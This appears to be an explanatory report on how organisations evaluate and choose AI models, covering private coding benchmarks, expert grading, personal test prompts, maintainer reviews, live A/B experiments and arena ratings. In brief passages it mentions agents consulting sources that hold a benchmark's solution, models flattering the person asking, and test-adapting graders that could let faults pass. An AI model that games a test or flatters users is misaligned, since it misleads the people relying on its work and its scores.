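When a test suite's tasks are replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Cursor reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum effort setting, scored 67.2% on CursorBench 3.2 but only 40.9% on version 4.1, which added longer tasks and changed others. A team that compared a new model's score on version 4.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on version 3.2 could easily reject a better model. The team can avoid this by rerunning its current model whenever the tasks change.

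### CursorBench

Most teams would have to search old tickets and chat messages to match each request with its fix. Cursor has a tool, Cursor Blame, that traces committed code back to the request that led an AI agent to write it. The request becomes the task, and the committed code becomes the reference solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's own codebase, which reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. Jain says that Cursor refreshes the suite every few months.

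The prompts are deliberately short. Anthropic describes one that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model corrects the mistake. The prompts can still require long work, such as investigating the logs of a live system. By version 3, a typical task involved about twice as many files and lines of code as in version 1.

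A prompt that vague has many acceptable answers, so fixed tests would reject some of them. Cursor instead uses agentic graders, AI agents that assess each solution. Jain calls their scoring reliable but gives no figures for how often the graders agree with programmers.

The way Cursor collects tasks may also bias the test. Cursor Blame can find only requests that ended in committed code, so it would miss those where an agent failed and the programmer gave up. An AI agent also wrote at least the first draft of each traced solution. If the graders rely heavily on that solution, they may favour models that write in a similar way. A team that copies the method should add some abandoned requests, with solutions written by people.

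The table gives a selection of the scores on CursorBench 4.1 at the start of December 2026.

| Model | Effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 54.5% | $3.87 |
| Grok 4.7 | Extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 |
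| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Max | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Many buyers will care about the prices in the last column as much as the scores. Haiku 5.5 does about as well as Grok 4.7 for roughly a ninth of the price, and Fable 5.2 costs more than four times as much as Gemini 4 Neon without scoring higher. Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance. Its table includes no model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, so it doesn't help a team considering one.

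Jain argues that CursorBench separates leading models better than public benchmarks do, and that its rankings are closer to the results of Cursor's live experiments with users. Wide gaps between scores alone do not show that a test is good, because a test of an irrelevant skill could also produce them. The agreement with the live experiments is the stronger argument, but another company's programmers may ask for quite different things than Cursor's users do.

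### FrontierCode

Cognition released FrontierCode on 8 June 2026 to test whether a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, would merge a model's code. The code has to pass the tests, but a maintainer may still reject a working change because it touches unrelated files, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain.

More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in the first version, spending over 40 hours on each. The tasks come from 36 open-source projects. Some tasks combine several past changes, and others come from requests that the maintainers wrote freely. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, but the model also receives the project's rules for testing and style.

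Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level, averages the scores and reports the level with the highest average.

Lu and colleagues use several kinds of grader within one rubric:

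- Ordinary automated tests check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else.
- The grader also runs the tests that the model wrote on the original code, where they must fail. If they pass, they don't detect the bug.
- Limits on files and line counts catch changes that spread too far.
- An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability.

Cognition also built a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to adapt the tests to each solution before running them, so that valid solutions aren't rejected over details such as function names. This could have prevented the rejection of correct answers to the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. But the model could also change the tests in a way that lets a real fault pass, so a team that adopts this approach should try it on solutions it knows are wrong.

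One published task shows how demanding the rubrics are. It asks for a function called LOG_WARNING, to be used wherever the program prints a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical to what the function would produce, but if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

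OpenAI's auditors treated unstated requirements as defects in SWE-bench, whereas Cognition makes inferring them a large part of the test. The two positions are compatible if a good programmer could work out the requirement from the code. Nobody could guess the function name in the Pylint task, but anyone who finds a bug can check whether it occurs elsewhere, which is one thing FrontierCode 2.0 tests. The LOG_WARNING rule is a less clear case. Some maintainers would merge Opus 4.8's version and tidy it later, and a score of zero is misleading for teams that work that way. Such differences are a good reason for a team to write its own rubric instead of relying on Cognition's.

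Lu and colleagues say their graders make 81% fewer errors than those of other leading benchmarks. Elsewhere in the same post, the 81% refers only to false passes, and the comparison is only with SWE-Bench Pro. Either would be a large improvement, but the figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and outsiders can't check it because the tasks are private.

The projects themselves are public, however, so an agent with internet access might find the accepted fix. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version distinguishes legitimate internet use from consulting sources that contain the solution. A run flagged for consulting such sources now scores zero. Cognition could have cut off internet access altogether, but programmers use the internet constantly, so the test would have been less like real work.

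Version 2.0 followed on 27 October 2026. It covers 55% more projects, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project originally accepted, up from 60% in the first version, so a model that has memorised the original fix may still fail. Cognition published these scores at launch, using each model's best effort level.

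| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 11 points to 28. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, seven weeks after Cognition advertised it with its score on version 1.1. The newer tasks may require skills that SWE-2 lacks, or Cognition may have fitted the model too closely to the older ones. We can't tell which from the scores, but Cognition deserves credit for publishing them.

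CursorBench and FrontierCode also rank some models differently. On CursorBench 4.1, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort scored 56.5%, two points above Opus 5.5 at the same setting. On FrontierCode 2.0, it was 19 points behind Opus 5.5. The tasks, harnesses and effort settings all differ, so both results could be right. A team with its own suite could compare the models on its own kind of work instead of guessing which benchmark is closer to it.

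### Expert graders outside programming

A marketing plan or a legal memo has no automated tests, so a private suite for such work depends on people's judgment. The best-known template is OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, any files needed and a finished product made by a human expert.

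In a blind comparison, another professional from the same occupation judges whether the model's work is better than the expert's, worse or about as good. When OpenAI published the first results in September 2025, a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best. Graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the method is still useful.

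A small team can do the same with a few old proposals or reports. It should remove names and put the original and the model's version in the same template, because a familiar layout or phrase can reveal the author. The original author should not be a grader. The choice of original also matters, since beating a rushed report is not much of an achievement.

In OpenAI's study, blind grading took more than an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A team that required 95% agreement from an LLM judge on work like this would be asking for more consistency than its own staff could manage.

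OpenAI published 220 of the tasks for other researchers and kept the rest private. Anyone testing a newer model on the public tasks has to consider contamination again.

### What a suite costs

At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. That doesn't include the time Cognition's researchers spent reviewing every task. Few companies could justify that much work just to choose a model.

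A team can build a private test suite with far less work if it starts from fixes that already have good tests. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents suggests beginning with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. If each takes three hours to restore, test and check, 30 tasks would take one person 90 hours, or a little over two weeks. Tasks that need a new rubric or a specialist's judgment will take longer, so it makes sense to add those later and only for work the team does often.

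Running the models can be cheap. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and 63 runs of one model cost $17.85, or about 28 cents each. Longer tasks and more expensive models raise the cost. At the average costs on CursorBench, running 30 tasks three times each would cost about $28 with Haiku 5.5 at high effort, $276 with Gemini 4 Neon at medium effort and $4,330 with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort.

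The easiest way to cut the cost of testing is to test fewer models. A team can use public scores and prices to narrow the field to two or three, run those at moderate effort, and use maximum effort only if the cheaper runs fall short. It can save people's time by using automated tests where they work and asking colleagues to review only a sample of the LLM judge's verdicts.

A team with a private test suite should be thorough in trying alternative solutions and reading the failures, because only its own staff can find mistakes. Kryukov and Petrov published every command, code change and verdict from their first two rounds so that strangers could look for mistakes too.

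## The case for personal tests and long use

Supporters of personal testing argue that people have to try models themselves because a model's usefulness depends on the user's tasks, habits and taste. For example, one programmer may want a finished patch with no commentary, while another who is new to the codebase wants every step explained. They can disagree about the same model and both be right, but even a company's own test suite gives them both the same score.

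Ethan Mollick compares choosing a model to hiring. Nobody would choose a vice-president by exam results alone, he writes in his One Useful Thing post, and a company should likewise interview a model before it advises hundreds of employees. He suggests that companies use something as thorough as GDPval, with realistic tasks and expert graders. He thinks a few favourite prompts can be enough for someone choosing a model for their own work.

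### What people do when they vibe-test

Many users call this informal testing vibe-testing. The person chooses both the prompts and the standards for judging the answers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about it in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had met one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work.

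The volunteers responded to social media posts aimed at a technical audience, and 92% used AI every day, so the figures probably overstate how common vibe-testing is. We also can't tell from the 86% figure whether the benchmark was misleading or the person's impression was too hasty.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, choosing them for variety. In one, from the website Tom's Guide, the prompt asked for an explanation that drew on cooking and suited a non-technical audience. People varied the tests in seven main ways, including how complex the task was, how much they left vague and how strictly they limited the answer. They judged the answers in eleven main ways, including correctness, clarity, how tiring an answer was to read, how hard the model was to steer, whether it gave consistent results when they tried again and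 whether it seemed human.

### How the user changes the winner

Itzhak and colleagues then built an automated version of vibe-testing to see whether such personal choices affect which model wins. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of how that person asks for things and what they value, then rewrites benchmark tasks as that person might phrase them. Two models attempt each task, and automated tests check their code. If only one solution passes, it wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity, and the result depends on how much the user cares about each. The judges see every pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the answer shown first.

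The researchers simulated the users by writing four profiles, from a beginner who wants code "very clear and well-explained" to an advanced developer who prefers efficient solutions and little guidance. As a control, they reworded the tasks without adding anything about the user, for instance by putting "Perform the following task:" in front.

The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on 100 exercises from an extended version of MBPP.

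| Simulated user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Reworded for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the original wording, all four users sent the same prompt, so the spread from 1% to 91% comes from differences in how the answers were judged. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. When the prompt showed that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons, presumably because it adapted its answers. Rewording the prompt neutrally made little difference.

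This suggests that anyone trying out a model would benefit from explaining what they need. A beginner who pastes in only an exercise may dislike the terse reply and reject the model that would have suited them better with that explanation.

The beginner's preference also reversed in the comparison between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1's share of wins rising from 9% to 94%. The changes were much smaller between two Qwen models of different sizes.

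The experiment involved no real users, and its judges may be unreliable. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were the models being compared, but they were also two of the three judges, and GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts. The results were mostly similar when a Qwen model did the rewriting. Six graduate students checked 32 comparisons between other pairs of models, and they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. But only eight of the 32 used the personalised prompts, on which the reversals depend, and agreement on those was low and inconclusive. The experiment makes it plausible that the best model depends on who is asking, but it doesn't show how often real people's preferences would change.

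### One favourite prompt

The simplest personal test is a prompt that someone gives to every new model. Mollick asks image and video models for an otter on a plane, and other models for the control panel of a starship. In a writing exercise, he asks for a paragraph about a person who has 47 words left to speak in their life and is holding their newborn. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a plain error by miscounting the words. GPT-5 favoured complicated metaphors, which only some readers will enjoy.

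Someone who has read dozens of answers to the same prompt learns how each model tends to answer and can quickly spot a large improvement. Small differences are harder to interpret. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke asks whether a drawing of a bird on a bicycle is better if the bird's feet are correctly on the pedals or if the wheels have spokes. Mollick also points out that models answer differently each time, so comparing one attempt from each is unfair.

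### When a personal test becomes famous

Goedecke's example comes from the best-known personal test. Since October 2024, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture stored as code that specifies each shape and its position, so a language model can draw one by writing text. The task is hard because the parts of the bicycle have to connect and the bird has to reach the pedals.

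Willison meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models, but he noticed that the more useful models generally drew better pelicans. That pattern broke in April 2026, when he compared two models on the day they were released (Willison, 2026). A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on his laptop beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. He very much doubted that the small model was more useful in general.

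By then many people suspected that companies were training their models on his prompt. Willison had answered them in November 2025, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* He argued mainly that a cheating company would get caught, because he would test any suspiciously good model on other creatures and other vehicles. He also quoted a denial from an OpenAI employee. When the Qwen model won in April, he had a "little glint of suspicion" and tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo on a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again. Once he published the result, that backup prompt was no longer secret.

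Testers can check for contamination by varying the prompt, just as they can by rewriting old mathematics problems. A model that has learned to draw one scene should do worse on similar ones. This takes only a few more prompts, but one new scene, such as a flamingo on a unicycle, isn't enough. A unicycle may be easier or harder to draw than the original bicycle, and any single drawing may turn out well by chance.

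In July 2026, Dylan Castillo ran a much larger version of this check in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, one of them Willison's. Seven models from different companies each drew every scene three times, producing 1,008 images for about $80. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each image from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense, and Castillo averaged the three scores.

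Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 scenes. These rankings don't settle much, because pelicans and bicycles may simply be hard to draw. Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimated several influences on the score at once:

score = company's general level + difficulty of the scene + company's extra for pelicans + company's extra for bicycles + company's extra for the two together + chance

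Suppose pelicans on bicycles usually score 0.5 points below a company's other drawings. If one company's pelicans score only 0.1 points below its other drawings, they have an unexplained advantage of 0.4 points, which could be a sign of special training.

Castillo found no clear sign of it. The companies' extras for pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, all well within chance. Their extras for bicycles ranged from −0.18 to +0.27, and only the highest, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, was statistically significant at the usual threshold. With 21 estimates in all, chance alone would produce about one such result. The largest extra for the exact combination was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but it was not significant.

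He also investigated a popular theory that models have memorised the whole composition. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and in no other scene did every picture face the same way. But this is weak evidence of memorisation, because 81% of all the bicycle pictures and 78% of all the pelican pictures also faced right, as did 19 of the 21 herons on bicycles.

The experiment could still have missed a modest amount of special training. The uncertainty in the estimates averaged about 0.6 points either way, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5. Castillo also didn't check whether the judge would give the same image the same score twice. The regression compares each company with the average of all seven, so if every company had trained equally on pelicans riding bicycles, the improvement would make the scene look easy in the results. The scene's low overall ranking makes this unlikely, but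 doesn't rule it out.

No choice of animals and vehicles could show whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawing in general, because that training would improve the results on all 48 scenes, just as a better model would. Castillo says that Google does this training openly. The improvement is real for someone who needs SVG drawings. It misleads only people who take a good drawing of a pelican as evidence that the model is also good at fixing bugs or writing reports.

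Varying the task as well as the subject helps with this. In November 2026, Willison wrote that Gemini's pelicans had "all been great for a while now", so he began using a harder prompt as well. It asks for a 3D animation, built from real map data, in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. He thought OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models handled the transformation less well than Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon did. He has already published this prompt in several posts, so he may soon need to replace it too.

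### Testing judgment without an answer key

Mistakes in a drawing are visible, but when a model gives business advice, there may be no right answer to compare it with. Mollick tested models' business advice by pitching GuacaDrone, a dubious company that would deliver guacamole by drone. He asked each model ten times to rate the idea's viability from 1 to 10.

Mollick would have given the idea a 2 at most, but the models rated it higher. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. A model that consistently rates ideas three or four points higher than another would push a company towards riskier decisions every time someone consulted it.

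With only one rating from each model, Mollick couldn't have known whether a high score reflected the model's general tendency or chance variation. Repeated ratings still don't show which model has better judgment, because a model that gave every idea a 2 would agree with Mollick about GuacaDrone but be useless as an adviser. A company that copies the method should include some ideas it considers good and check that they get higher ratings. It could also use its own past proposals, since it knows how those turned out. Famous business successes would be a poor choice, because they were probably in the model's training data.

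Models can flatter the person asking, so the company could also check the wording of the pitch by presenting the same idea once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. If the rating changes, the model is responding partly to who proposed the idea.

### A file of past failures

A prompt that is fun to run may have little to do with a person's work. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025), Edward Yang (ezyang) recommends collecting problems that models have failed to solve. When a leading model fails at something he expected it to get right on the first attempt, he considers saving the prompt with an automated test. The failure makes the test easier to write, because he already has a wrong answer and knows how he recognised it. He also tries to find a model or wording that passes, partly to check that the test works.

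For one of his tasks, Yang wanted to convert a recording of text in a terminal window into plain text. An existing program called agg converts such recordings into animated pictures. He gave a model agg's source code and asked for a new program that would produce text. The new program didn't start new frames at quite the same points as agg. It did so after he explained to the model how agg groups frames, but he thinks a good model shouldn't need the explanation, so he left it out of the saved task.

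Yang based his collection on one by Nicholas Carlini, who turned his own conversations with language models into nearly 100 tests. Most of the tests run the code a model writes to see whether it works.

Much of Yang's work involves changing existing projects, which is harder to reproduce. He suggests saving such tasks either by recording the exact version of the code, as a team does for a private test suite, or by saving only the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong. The second method is much less work and suits faults that are visible in the text of the answer. If a model keeps adding code that hides errors, for example, Yang can replay the conversation to see whether it still does. But the saved conversation contains the first model's earlier decisions, and another model might never have reached that point. Yang therefore expects this method to work best for testing changes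 to his instructions.

Because the file contains only failures, it is biased against the model that produced them. Suppose a model solves each of 40 problems half the time. It will fail about 20 on the first attempt, and those go into the file. If the same model tries those 20 again, it will pass about 10. A new model that also passes 10 may look much better than the old one when it is no better. Running the old model again alongside the new one solves this problem. It also helps to save some tasks that the old model did well, because a file of failures won't show whether the new model is worse at them.

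The file also needs regular additions. Simon Willison often advises people to save tasks that models fail, a tip he got from Mollick. But in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) admits that he had neglected his own collection while new models solved the tasks one by one. He would like companies to help by publishing prompts that their previous model failed and the new one can handle. These would show users what had changed, though a company would probably choose flattering examples.

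Software for running a personal collection of tests has become easier to use. In July 2026, Willison released smevals, a tool that runs a folder of tasks on several models and grades the results. He suggests letting a coding agent read the instructions and build the tests.

### Weeks of real work

Some strengths and weaknesses appear only in daily use, when people change their minds, build on the model's earlier work and discover its mistakes days later. A saved task has only a clear request and one answer. In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, Alderson was impressed by Gemini 3's taste in design, for which he knew of no benchmark. He was also impressed by how much longer he could work with a coding agent before the work went badly wrong, which by his impression was about five times as long as before.

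Forming such a view can take a long time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Willison used it as his main model for two weeks and concluded that it "rarely screws up". Goedecke recalls that the general mood at the launch was very negative. Three months later, he preferred a version of GPT-5 made for programming, because in his experience it solved more of the hard problems.

Goedecke gives a new model a problem that he is also working on. If the model fails, he has lost little time, and if it succeeds, he has a second opinion. The drawback is that he still has to do the work himself to understand the problem well enough to judge the answer. Even careful users can misjudge a model, especially when it knows more than they do.

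Willison's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 shows how little even intensive use can reveal. He had early access over a weekend in November 2025 and used it for a major revision of his database software, sqlite-utils. In two days the model did most of the work on changes to 39 files, adding 2,022 lines and deleting 1,173. When his access expired with a few jobs unfinished, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and continued at the same pace.

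He still thought Opus 4.5 was an excellent model, but he could no longer say that his work had shown a meaningful difference between it and Sonnet 4.5. The remaining jobs may have been easier, or his speed at reviewing code may have been the limit. The result is useful to a buyer either way, because Opus 4.5 cost two thirds more per token, and someone who can't notice the difference in their own work may not want to pay extra.

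Willison learned this only because he had to switch back. Someone who moves to a new model and stays there can compare it only with memories of the old one. A more careful user could alternate between the two models on similar jobs and note how much correcting each answer needed.

Long use may also lead someone to keep using several models. Nathan Lambert writes in the AI newsletter Interconnects that relying on just one of the models he uses would mean giving up a lot of capability, because each has its own uneven pattern of strengths.

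The main obstacle is time. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, recalls that the model considered "best", mostly on vibes, changed five times in November 2025. Two weeks with each of five models would take ten weeks. Most people can test only one or two at length, and even choosing those is difficult. When Goedecke wrote his post, he was still using GPT-5-Codex for most tasks and trying to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1-Codex was worth testing.

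## The case for measuring results in real work

Someone who uses a model for weeks learns how well it performs on their own work. A company with thousands of users can measure what happens to the model's output, such as how much of its code users keep and how often they have to ask again. Supporters of this approach regard every offline test (one run outside a working product) as a stand-in for those results.

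The billing fix described earlier shows how a stand-in can mislead. A model could handle every date correctly by copying the same calculation into four files. The automated tests would pass, but a colleague would send the change back. A team choosing a model cares more about the colleague's verdict. Contamination is also less of a concern in live work, because a request a user typed this morning has no published answer.

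### METR's maintainer review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. Its researchers asked maintainers of some of the projects in the benchmark to review models' solutions as if deciding whether to merge them, and compared their verdicts with the benchmark's.

Four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, reviewed 296 code changes on GitHub. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from existing attempts by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's automated tests had passed 265 of the changes. The researchers included the 31 that failed to check whether the tests were rejecting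 good work. They found a wrongly rejected solution on only one of 27 issues, so in the main analysis they assumed a maintainer would reject every change that failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, the human-written fixes that the projects had merged, without being told which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, although they rated most of the rest as nearly ready. Reviewers disagree about finishing touches, so a model shouldn't be expected to reach 100% either. The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted on 34% of the tasks would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

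On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is based on 47 reviews. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error leaves out this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so we can't tell whether that project has higher standards or that reviewer was stricter.

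### Why maintainers rejected working code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the benchmark's tests had missed a real fault. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Cognition's FrontierCode penalises both kinds of fault, while SWE-bench can't detect the second.

GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. That difference could have changed which model a buyer chose.

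The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by automated tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The researchers warn that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks.

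METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. METR also does not say that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

The reviews differed somewhat from real ones because the issues were old, the projects' usual automated checks weren't running, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes. The researchers also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

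Subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would also be a mistake, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025 and models have improved a lot since. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than automated scores, but it largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

The study measures the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers, but it can't detect contamination. A model that had memorised a gold patch would submit code that the project had already merged, so a maintainer would probably accept it.

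### How a live experiment works

The maintainers who reviewed code for METR knew that nobody would use it. In a live experiment, often called an A/B test, a company by contrast gives real users different versions of its product and compares the results.

The company has to assign the versions at random. If a coding tool lets people choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, they may save the expensive model for their hardest problems and delete more of its code even though it is the better model. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of easy and hard work, so the model is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance.

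The company also needs a way to measure results. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses. One is the Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a fixed period. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error trace probably wasn't.

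A single measure can mislead. Cursor reported in September 2025 that a new version of Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type, had a 28% higher acceptance rate and made 21% fewer suggestions. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is roughly 1.01. The new version may still be better because it interrupts people less, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate would think it had become much more helpful.

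For this reason, experimenters add guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse while the main one improves. Response time, cost and the number of failed commands are natural choices for a coding agent, and Cursor tracks measures like these. A team should choose its main measure and guardrails before it sees any results, because some measures in a long list will improve by chance.

A live experiment can also show that an upgrade isn't worth its cost. Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, found a negligible difference in the agent's quality and dropped the idea.

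### Cursor's search experiment

Cursor's agent can search a codebase with grep, which finds text that matches a pattern, or with semantic search, which finds code by its meaning. For example, a semantic search for "where do we handle authentication?" can find a file that never uses the word "authentication". In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain tested what semantic search adds by removing it for one group of users and comparing them with a group that still had it and used the same model.

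| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline questions about codebases | 12.5% higher accuracy with semantic search, on average |
| Live, all codebases | 0.3% more code kept with it |
| Live, codebases of at least 1,000 files | 2.6% more code kept with it |
| Live, users' replies | 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-ups without it |

The offline test correctly predicted that the tool would help, but it was a poor guide to how much the average user would gain, because its questions all required finding something in the code, while many live requests don't need a search. A tool's value also evidently depends on the product around it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that adding a similar tool to GitHub's own coding agent reduced task time by 2% with no change in quality.

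Heule and colleagues don't say how many people took part, how long the experiment ran or how uncertain the results are. They also don't say whether 0.3% means 0.3 percentage points or a relative change. These omissions matter because small effects take large experiments to detect. If users normally kept 80% of the agent's changes, a company would need about 280,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 points. About 3,700 would be enough for a rise of 2.6 points. Cursor may well have had enough users to detect both, but readers can't check.

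The same problem affects Jain's claim that CursorBench rankings follow live results more closely than public benchmarks do. He published a supporting chart, but he describes the live results only as a combination of "high-level proxies" for interaction and output quality, without naming the measures or explaining how Cursor weighted them. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, an independent commentary, accepts the method as good engineering but objects that outsiders can't verify any of its results.

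Even if the claim is true, CursorBench and the live experiments may agree partly because both run models in the same harness, Cursor. A model that works well with Cursor's tools should do well in both.

### Turning votes into ratings

People who have no product to experiment on can consult a preference arena, a site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. LMArena (2025) argued that its constant supply of new prompts reduces the contamination that affects fixed benchmarks.

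A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in games and sports. It gives every model a rating, chosen so that the predicted results fit the actual votes as closely as possible. If *RA* and *RB* are the ratings of models A and B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

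P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

| A's lead in points | Share of votes A should win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

A model with a 50-point lead loses 43 votes in 100. Only the difference between ratings matters, so a rating of 1,400 means nothing by itself.

The formula can also compare models that were never paired directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should win 64% of votes against C. This assumes that one number can describe a model's quality for everybody. In the simulations by Itzhak and colleagues, beginners and advanced developers preferred different models, and a single rating would average out that difference. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two confident answers is correct.

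### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second in the arena. The entry was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model Meta released to developers.

The arena has a setting meant to separate an answer's content from its length and formatting. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the experimental version fell to fifth place under that setting. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version entered at 32nd, below several models that had been out for months.

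Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised models. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena promised to update its rules and complained that Meta should have been clearer about customising the model to appeal to voters.

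The votes may have been sound, but they were of little use to developers because they were for a model that developers couldn't download.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

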